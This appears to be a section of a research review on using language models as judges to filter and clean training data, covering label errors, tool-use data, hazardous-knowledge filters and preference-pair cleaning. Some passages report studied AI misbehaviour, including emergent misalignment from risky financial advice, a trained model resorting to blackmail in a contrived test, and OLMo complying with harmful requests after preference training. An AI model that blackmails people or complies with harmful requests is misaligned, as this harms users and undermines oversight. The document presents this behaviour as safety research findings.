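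A model that judges labels well on one dataset may not do so on another. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested two models as judges of image labels. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older image classifier got wrong, the estimated label error rate was 10% (interval 5% to 16%), based on one person's blind labels. The two judges found errors in only 4% of the photographs and missed most of the errors the person had found.

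Guo also shows that deleting every example that models get wrong could discard useful data. In ImageNet, a standard image collection, 61% of the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong were mislabeled, compared with 11% of images overall. The other 39% had correct labels, and some were the hard cases that a new model most needs to learn. Having people recheck disputed examples is therefore safer than deleting them automatically. In *LAMUS* (2026), annotators did this for a collection of Texas criminal cases, rereading each flagged sentence in its full legal context.

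### Six properties of tool-use data

Real datasets also have faults other than wrong labels. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examined data that teaches models to use outside software. Each example pairs a user's request with a sequence of calls to software functions that should fulfil it. The researchers annotated 50 examples from each of two synthetic datasets, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, on six properties. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge.

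The first figure in each cell is the share of noisy pairs that the judge caught, and the second is its precision.

| Property | A pair is noisy if | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The request lacks necessary details | 84%, 70% | 86%, 75% |
| Coherence | The parts of the request don't belong together | 77%, 62% | 100%, 50% |
| Solvability | The available functions can't fulfil the request | 78%, 70% | 50%, 75% |
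| Parameter alignment | A call has missing or invented values | 92%, 63% | 80%, 74% |
| Sufficiency | The calls don't cover the whole request | 60%, 64% | 50%, 80% |
| Minimality | Some calls are unnecessary | 63%, 95% | 57%, 88% |
| All six together | It fails any of the six tests | 95%, 89% | 90%, 74% |

Asking the judge directly whether a pair had a property worked poorly for three of the six properties, so Iskander and colleagues replaced those questions with more concrete tasks. For specificity, the judge lists the details the request requires, then copies each one from the request or marks it as missing. A request for the films of "a famous actor" fails because it contains no name to copy. On ToolBench, the published scores imply that the judge caught 9 of 25 vague requests with the direct question and 21 with the new task, while false alarms rose only from 7 to 9.

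For coherence, the judge decides whether each sentence follows logically from the one before. Judging sentence by sentence raised the number of incoherent requests it caught from 6 to 10 of 13, with six false alarms both times. For parameter alignment, the judge first extracts the values from the request and then compares them with those in the calls. The share of errors caught rose from 71% to 92%, but precision fell from 69% to 63%. Newer models may not need these steps, but the method is still worth trying because a list of extracted details is easier to check than a verdict alone.

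Fifty pairs are too few to measure some of these properties. The 100% for coherence on ToolAlpaca comes from a single incoherent request. The human labels are also uncertain for some properties. When the annotators labelled the same 20 pairs, their average kappa was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability.

The combined F1 for ToolBench was 0.92, and Iskander and colleagues consider the method reliable. However, flagging all 50 pairs in the sample would have given about the same F1, because at most nine were clean. The scores imply that the judge flagged five of those clean pairs. On ToolAlpaca, it flagged 9 of 21 clean pairs.

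These high false positive rates come partly from combining the tests. A pair fails if any of the six tests flags it, so each test can add false positives. If six independent tests each flagged 15% of clean pairs, together they would flag 62%. A developer who adds criteria to a filter should measure the false positive rate of the whole filter as well as that of each test.

A filter this strict can still be useful when data is plentiful. A model trained on 10,000 ToolBench pairs that passed all six tests completed 52% of test requests, compared with 35% for one trained on 10,000 random pairs and 45% for one trained on 73,000 unfiltered pairs.

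### What a filter removed by mistake

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, used Llama-3.1-70B as a judge to clean two test sets of questions and answers about technical manuals. The model rated each pair for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, for a total of up to 10 points, and the researchers removed every pair that scored less than 10. The procedure would be the same for training data.

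Human experts had labelled 24 of 100 sampled pairs as ill-formed, meaning that the question or answer was vague, incomplete or impossible to understand out of context. The judge removed 17 of these 24 (about 71%). Bhushan and colleagues don't report how many well-formed pairs it removed, but we can roughly estimate the number from their other figures.

| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
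| Pairs before filtering | 425 | 2,269 | 2,694 |
| Pairs removed | 112 | 715 | 827 |
| Ill-formed share in the human sample | 18% | 30% | – |
| Estimated ill-formed pairs removed | 54 | 482 | 536 |
| Estimated well-formed pairs removed | 58 | 233 | 291 |

If the judge caught 71% of the ill-formed pairs in each book, about a third of the removed pairs would have been well-formed, and the filter would have discarded 15% of all the well-formed pairs. It would also have cut the ill-formed share from about 28% to 12%. Because the human samples are small, the well-formed share of the removed pairs could be anywhere from about 5% to 65%. Reading 100 of the removed pairs would have given a much more precise figure.

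Some of these removals may be correct by the judge's own criteria. The experts looked for ill-formed pairs, but the judge could also deduct a point for limited usefulness, and losing one point was enough for a pair to be removed. The accuracy points are the least trustworthy part of the total score, because the prompt gave the judge the question and answer but not the manual.

### Problems with the reference

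A judge can have high overall agreement with human labels and still be usually wrong on one type of verdict. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge decided whether clinical text revealed a sensitive diagnosis. It matched a blinded human annotator on 85% of 300 texts, with a kappa of 0.72, which most researchers would accept. An annotator then reviewed every positive verdict based on symptoms alone, and reversed 118 of 186 (63%) on the reference labels for patients and 890 of 1,084 (82%) on text written by models.

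Sometimes the reference scores come partly from another model. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) compared 12 judges, each with an English and a Romanian prompt, on 100 texts scored for educational value. The typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.96 to 1.61 points, which is large when a filter keeps pages that score 3 or more out of 5. One student had scored 50 of the texts, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored the other 50. Some of a judge's measured error could therefore reflect disagreement with a classifier trained on scores from a model that rated texts 0.77 points higher than people did in the small study described earlier.

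Even two careful human efforts can disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo compared two human relabellings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The first found 11.1% of the original labels wrong and the second 15.7%, and they agreed on 86% of images. These figures imply that both found the original label wrong in only about 6.4% of images, with a kappa of about 0.4. A judge that reproduced the first relabelling perfectly would have a precision of only about 58% measured against the second, and would seem to miss more than half of the errors.

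Some disagreement comes from ambiguous examples. Brunello and colleagues found that 18% of the FOLIO examples and 51% of the MALLS examples had more than one defensible translation. They counted ambiguity separately from error, so a judge could mark a sentence as ambiguous without calling its translation wrong. A test with only "right" and "wrong" labels would count some reasonable verdicts as mistakes.

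### Whose label an expert prefers

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested researchers' usual assumption that when a person and a model disagree, the person is right. Three trained people and five models labelled messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant, choosing from 72 topics and teaching activities. An education expert who had not done any of the labelling then compared pairs of label sets for the same message, without knowing who or what had produced them.

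Judged by agreement with human labels, the usual standard, the models did badly. The researchers measured agreement as the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. It averaged 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model. However, in the 515 comparisons where the expert had a preference between the person's labels and the model's, the expert chose the person's 51.5% of the time, which is well within chance of 50%.

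The average depends on the choice of models, which varied widely.

| Model | Expert preferred the model's labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

Only the two lowest results differ significantly from 50%. A model's agreement with the human labels did not reliably predict the expert's choice either. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but the expert preferred it less often.

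Human labellers can agree on a label and still be wrong, at least in this expert's opinion. They agreed fairly well on when a message was about language skills, but in disputed cases the expert endorsed that label 61% of the time when a model had applied it and 30% of the time when a person had. For tiered scaffolding (teaching support adjusted to a pupil's level), the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses and only 27% of the models' uses. Most of these percentages are based on about 18 disputed cases or fewer.

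Liu and colleagues conclude that the human labellers all tended to apply some labels too rarely. The labellers had trained together for three rounds and written a common protocol, which would make them more consistent even if their reading wasn't the best one. Another explanation is that the expert preferred fuller sets of labels. The labellers applied an average of 1.5 labels per message, compared with 1.6 to 2.1 for the three highest-ranked models. GPT-4o, which did poorly, left 41% of messages unlabelled. The study had only one expert, so it can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that agreement and an outsider's preference can differ.

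### When human agreement is a fair standard

Agreement is most informative when people work independently and can check their answers against something other than each other's opinions. The physicians in Ye and colleagues' study had patient notes and published scoring rules, so a match between a physician and a model is good evidence that both are right. For FOLIO, a logic program can test whether a conclusion follows from the translated sentences. On the original data, its results differed from the official labels 18% of the time, a sign of problems that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Criteria such as educational value or writing style have no such check, so agreement on them may show only that the raters learned the same conventions.

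The type of fault also matters, because people often overlook the same things. Nahum and colleagues also hired crowd workers, whose agreement was barely above chance. Of the examples that three workers unanimously called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and final labels. The experts also missed errors. When they changed a label after discussion, 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had found a problem the other had missed.

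*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) has a model propose possible errors for people to accept or reject, because the original human explanations often left errors out. Two annotators who checked 150 examples this way agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. This method can find errors that people miss, but it also gives the model some influence over the reference labels, so the same model shouldn't then be tested against them.

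A developer checking a judge can have an expert settle its disagreements with the human labels, without telling the expert which label came from which source. The expert should also label a random sample of the examples where the two labels agree, because reviewing only the disagreements misses any errors the judge and the human labelers share.

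## What happens when models are retrained on judged data

A judge's accuracy matters to a developer only if it leads to a better trained model, and it doesn't always. The *QuRating* judge's verdicts on writing style matched its developers' on nearly all clear-cut pairs, yet selecting data by style barely improved the trained model. Testing a judge this way requires training one model on the filtered data and another on a comparison set. That takes far more compute than checking verdicts, and few studies report both the judge's accuracy and the result of retraining.

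### A filter for dangerous knowledge

Anthropic measured both in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about weapons of mass destruction from a pretraining corpus. They built six kinds of classifier, including a judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the unwanted content), a much smaller model they had fine-tuned on labelled examples, a simple word-based classifier, and a search for names from a fixed list.

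The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some with language models. For clean documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For noisy ones, a version of the same model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On this set, the prompted judge had an F1 of 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94.

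Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the small model did the main scan, either alone or with an additional check. Chen, Tucker and colleagues then pretrained models on filtered and unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. Filtering with the small model alone lowered the pretrained model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose.

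Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, and adding the prompted judge as a second step made the filter worse. The model trained on data from this two-step filter scored slightly higher on WMDP than a model trained on unfiltered data. The rise may be chance, since each score has an uncertainty of about 0.4 points, but the two-step filter clearly did not lower the score, which the small model had done alone.

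Chen, Tucker and colleagues suspect a *distribution shift*, meaning that the real documents differed from the test documents. Every test document was an answer to an exam question, and the clean and noisy ones came from different exams, so a classifier could do well by recognising the subject. A web page may have one dangerous passage in a long, otherwise harmless article. They also suggest that the definition of harm is too subtle to put in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples.

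The order of the steps may have made the problem worse. If the judge reread only the documents the small model had flagged, it could put documents back into the corpus but could not catch any that the small model had missed. A judge that was too lenient with real web pages would then undo much of the first step. The researchers read some of the flagged documents and found that these contained the information they wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision, but it doesn't show how much the filter missed.

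Missed documents matter more for this criterion than for most. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that good labels are expensive and that a model that learns efficiently may pick up a capability from just a few mislabelled examples. Its method filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, and models trained this way responded better to later refusal training than a model trained on unfiltered data.

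A filter's effect can also outlast some attempts to undo it. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers fine-tuned filtered models on 300 million tokens of biology papers that experts had labelled hazardous, the kind of papers the exam questions came from. All the models improved on the exam, but the filtered ones still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline.

### Harmful advice in a known mixture

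A judge succeeded most clearly on a mixture in which researchers knew the source of every example. Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. A model trained on the whole mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time.

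They then scored all 12,000 examples with several methods, removed the 6,000 with the highest scores under each, and retrained. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which read each example and rated it from −5 to 5. The alternatives use a model's internal workings:

- A *probe* is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) that separates text showing a behaviour from text that doesn't.
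- The activation method compares the change that training made to the model's activations on each example with the change on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- EK-FAC, a gradient-based method, estimates how much each example influenced the trained model's answers.

| How the researchers chose 6,000 examples | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
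| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge found 97.3% of the harmful examples and flagged 2.7% of the benign ones. The 163 harmful examples it missed made up 2.7% of the remaining data, too few to produce any misaligned answers in the test. The test used eight questions with 100 answers each, so it could have missed a true rate of misaligned answers of up to about 0.4%.

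The conditions were favourable because financial advice is easy to tell from general chat, half of the data was noisy, and the researchers knew how many examples to remove. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of the examples were harmful, only about 27% of the flagged examples would be harmful.

Even in this simple test, removing more harmful examples did not always produce a better model. EK-FAC removed 191 more harmful examples than the activation method, but the model retrained on its filtered data gave misaligned answers twice as often. Some harmful examples may do more damage than others, or results may vary a lot between training runs.

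### Habits that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee had built this mixture to check their tools before using them on a harder problem. They took OLMo 3 7B, an open model, at the stage before it learns to act as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples from its official training set. To save computation they used *LoRA*, which trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. They then looked for the sources of seven habits:

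- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical theories
- leaning towards liberal politics
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

For each habit, the researchers removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method had ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. Only refusal fell clearly more than it did after random removal. Removing the examples that one probe ranked highest seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that training run had failed to turn the model into an assistant.

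After 10% of the examples were removed, the retrained model still told users that their feelings were valid just as often. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", so the removal could easily have included all of them.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The model may learn these habits from weak signals spread across the whole dataset, rather than from any small group of examples. Or it may have learned them earlier, as part of an assistant character that almost any chat training brings out. They favour the second explanation for most of the habits. When they trained the model only on coding problems, most of the habits still appeared, although bold type and validating feelings were weaker and refusal didn't increase. Refusal did increase when they added the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for it to the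 coding data.

OLMo's earlier training included a dataset from which the developers later took some of the fine-tuning examples, which supports this account. Rosser and Lee repeated two of the removal experiments on a version of the model from before that earlier training. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but less well than they had expected.

The judge also had an unusually hard task. The researchers prompted it to ignore an example's topic and look for patterns, such as deference or hedging, that might indirectly encourage the habit after training. It therefore had to predict the effect of training, whereas judges in most filters look for a property of the text. The prompt can't explain the whole failure, because the other methods failed on the same habits. In another experiment, the researchers deleted bold formatting symbols from the training data,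 and the retrained model used bold type as often as before.

One reader tried to reproduce the experiment on bold type and found that deleting the symbols did help if it covered the right examples and not just the coding data. The reader also found that the model used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment, so fine-tuning would account for much less of the habit. The reader cautioned that this quick replication could be wrong in subtle ways. Another reader called the title mildly misleading, and one of the researchers agreed that the work has no bearing on pretraining filters.

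The fine-tuned model also gave a usable answer in only 49% of tests, compared with 98% for the official model and 14.5% before fine-tuning. Some of the habits the researchers measured may therefore have been little more than the ability to answer like a chatbot, which a developer wouldn't want to filter out.

### Replacing responses instead of removing them

Replacing a bad example with a better one might work where deleting it fails, if the model responds to the deletion by falling back on a habit it already has. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), an informal research update, offers some evidence. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training set, with responses from a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trained model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail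 in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the researchers used the same prompts with the responses from OLMo's own dataset.

They then used a judge to find the prompts most likely to be responsible for each trait. It flagged 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date and 540 where either involved role play. Dropping the date prompts had almost no effect on date confusion, and dropping the role-play prompts had almost no effect on blackmail. Keeping the prompts but replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's removed each trait.

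The judge had evidently found examples that mattered, but the result depended on whether they were dropped or replaced. A test that only dropped them would have suggested that the judge's selections were useless. Google DeepMind argues that when the examples are missing, related behaviour from the rest of the data "leaks in". But replacement is a larger change than removal, and it requires a source of responses without the unwanted trait. The approach also had limits, because a third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended much more on the prompts than on who had written the responses.

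### A probe that beat a judge

A more realistic test of a judge involved 378,000 preference pairs and a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B refused most harmful requests before preference training. Afterwards it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to find the pairs responsible.

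The researchers used GPT-5-mini as a judge to score both responses in every pair for toxicity from 0 to 100, then ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. They also built a probe from 150 prompts on which the model had begun to comply, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between their two responses matched the model's change toward compliance. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training.

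Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe cut harmful responses by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by the judge or by a gradient-based method. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the smallest number tested, the judge and the gradient-based method did better than the probe. A developer who could remove only a few examples might therefore have preferred the judge to the probe.

The probe probably had an advantage because it came from examples of the exact fault, whereas toxicity is a much broader criterion. A rude poem may be toxic without teaching a model to comply whenever a request has a word limit. A longer prompt that covered both harm and obedience to formatting instructions, with worked examples, made no significant difference. The judge easily beat the probe on the mixture of financial advice and chat, where the unwanted property was plain from the text.

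Goodfire reports that running the probe over the dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To build it, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 prompts, then sampled 100 responses to each prompt, both with and without a formatting instruction, from each of two versions of OLMo 2. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses. At the price per response implied by the judge's $500, the scoring alone would have cost about $2,000. A developer could probably build a similar probe with far fewer samples, but would still need a judge to score them.

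The dataset's developers had several models answer each prompt and used GPT-4o as a judge to grade the answers against a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and a randomly picked one of the others became the rejected response. In many of the pairs that the probe ranked highest, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. Those pairs are noisy if the criterion is harmlessness, although GPT-4o may have applied its rubric correctly.

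Swapping the labels on the 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. Dropping every pair that involved any of the four worst of the 20 source models reduced harmful responses by 84%, with no significant loss. When noisy examples come mostly from a few sources, a developer may not need to judge every example accurately.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found that probes run more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods but become less reliable when the training data is very different from the situations in which the behaviour appears. They used a simple probe to select the safest 5% of OpenAssistant, a set of real conversations. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on all of the data, and gave fewer harmful answers.

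To use a judge or a probe, a developer has to name the unwanted behaviour in advance. Goodfire has also grouped training pairs by the changes they cause, without naming a behaviour first. This can reveal behaviours that few developers would think to write a criterion for. According to Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, later work of this kind found that preference training had made the model more likely to write comic stories in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond.

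### Removing or flipping preference labels

Swapping labels worked better than removing pairs in Goodfire's experiment, but a broader comparison suggests that removal works better. Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets in *Clean First, Align Later*. They trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned version with *DPO*, a standard method that adjusts a model directly from preference pairs, and compared each result with the same model trained on the original data.

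One method used GPT-4o to score both responses in a pair and flagged the pair if the rejected response scored higher. Another used six public reward models and flagged the pair if more than half preferred the rejected response. For each method, the researchers tried both removing the flagged pairs and flipping their labels.

The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers. The percentage in brackets is the share of 200 comparisons in which the model won or tied against the one trained on the original data.

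| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 (49%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73%) | 5.66 (47%) |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 (57%) | 3.99 (58.5%) | 5.75 (62.5%) | 5.30 (51.5%) |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65%) | 8.48 (77%) | 6.83 (75%) |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |

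Five of the methods had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal gave the higher reward score in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither response to such a prompt is likely to be good, so flipping the label can't repair the pair. Flipping also gives a wrong label to every correctly labeled pair that was flagged by mistake, whereas removal only loses a good example.

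In Goodfire's data, by contrast, the flagged pairs typically had one compliant response and one refusal, so reversing the label fixed the error. The better treatment seems to depend on whether the noise is in the label or the text.

Removing pairs by a majority vote of six reward models raised the reward score on all four datasets. Removing the pairs GPT-4o flagged raised it on three, mostly by a small amount, and lowered it on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li examined pairs from HH-RLHF on which the two methods disagreed and found the responses usually similar in quality. When both responses were harmful, GPT-4o still had to score one above the other, so it kept the pair about half the time. The reward models tended to split on such pairs, which made removal more likely.

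They conclude that several judges work better than one. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it also compares a prompted model with models trained specifically to score responses. A stricter vote, which flagged a pair only if all six reward models agreed, used just as many judges, but removing the pairs it flagged from PKU-SafeRLHF gave a reward of only 3.27. Those pairs are a subset of the ones the majority flagged, so removing a few pairs roughly halved the score, while removing more raised it by a third. Data quality alone can hardly explain that, and single training runs on this dataset may be unstable.

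GPT-4o also decided the wins and ties, which could have favoured the data it had cleaned. Even so, the model trained on its selections lost more than half of the comparisons on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. The reward scores could likewise favour the vote, because they came from a reward model. Yeh and Li chose one that was not on the voting panel, but different reward models may still score responses similarly. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models that tied in 20% of comparisons would each have a share of 60%, so 50% is not a neutral result.

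One of the strongest alternatives to the vote selected data without checking the labels. It kept the 6,000 prompts with the most topic and task tags, a rough measure of complexity, and the model trained on them won or tied 76% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 78% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts rather than from removing wrong labels.

Removing the pairs flagged by the majority vote also usually raised the reward score in other settings. It did so in 26 of 28 comparisons with seven other training algorithms, and in 11 of 16 with four other base models. Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so the benchmark can't measure any method's true or false positive rate.

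### More data or cleaner data

Filtering also shrinks the dataset, and in pretraining the loss of data can eventually outweigh the gain in quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions of the same sample. For a model with 15 million parameters, most filters helped however long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions.

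The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens. Training a model for 10 billion tokens would have used each document in that version about 700 times, but each document in the unfiltered sample only about 15 times. The researchers also added junk on purpose. Documents with their words in random order, which still show which words occur together, hurt small models, but a model with 330 million parameters did slightly better with most amounts of them than with none.

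None of the five filters used a prompted judge, and the researchers mainly measured how well the models predicted other text. They note that false content that looks exactly like good text could still do harm, although they didn't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. A factual accuracy judge is supposed to catch that kind of noise, so the results are a stronger argument against strict filters for general quality than against filters for truth or safety.

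They also estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered data might begin to outperform data selected by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training. A model with a trillion parameters would reach that total after training on the whole pool about 700 times. With less compute than that, a developer who can train on only part of the pool has good reason to select the higher-quality data.

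### Judged quality and classifier performance

In very small datasets, a few dozen examples can determine the result, and a judge's choices may be a poor guide to which examples will help a model. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, studied synthetic training examples in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Each language had two tasks, sorting news by topic and identifying the sentiment of a text, for eight tests in all.

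Qwen2.5-14B wrote labelled examples, and a larger model from the same family judged whether each label was correct. Five selection methods each chose 64 examples from the same pool. The researchers added each set to 64 human-labelled examples and trained a small classifier on the resulting 128. They scored each classifier by *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for each class.

| Selection method | Labels the judge accepted | Macro-F1 |
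|---|---|---|
| The first 64 examples | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality, as in *AlpaGasus* | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| Automatic rejection rules, then random choice | 83.6% | 0.133 |
| Automatic rejection rules, then a combined score | 90.4% | 0.163 |

The method whose labels the judge accepted most often produced a slightly worse classifier than taking the first 64 examples. The rank correlation between the judge's acceptance rate and macro-F1, calculated within each of the eight tests, averaged 0.04 and was positive in four tests and negative in four.

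Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that strict selection may discard examples that the classifier needs to separate classes. They also point out that the acceptance rates are all fairly high, which leaves little room to distinguish between methods. The best-performing selection was the least varied of the five, so variety doesn't seem to explain the results.

This is weak evidence that accurate judging fails to help. With only five methods, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5 by chance alone, so the average over eight tests is compatible with a true value between about −0.3 and 0.4. All the classifiers did badly, and in three tests nearly every method produced the same score. When the researchers left those three out, the correlation between the five methods' average acceptance rates and their average macro-F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.50. They describe the mismatch as stronger on the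 remaining five tests because the best classifier's lead grew, but the higher correlation suggests it was weaker. They also ran each test with a single random seed.

No speakers of the four languages checked the judge's verdicts. The judge may have assessed the labels correctly but still chosen examples that didn't help training, or it may have accepted wrong labels in languages it handled poorly, especially when a model from its own family wrote the examples. A developer would need a new criterion in the first case and a new judge in the second.

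### Traits carried by innocuous-looking data

Some unwanted data may look clean to any judge. In a 2025 experiment on what researchers call *subliminal learning*, a model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and another copy of the model trained only on those numbers became fonder of cats. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open models the effect depends on the size of the LoRA add-on, mostly disappears when the system prompt in testing differs from the one in training, and vanishes when training updates all the weights. Subliminal learning is also unlikely to explain the traits that survived filtering in Google DeepMind's experiments, because the model that wrote the responses and the model trained on them had different starting weights.
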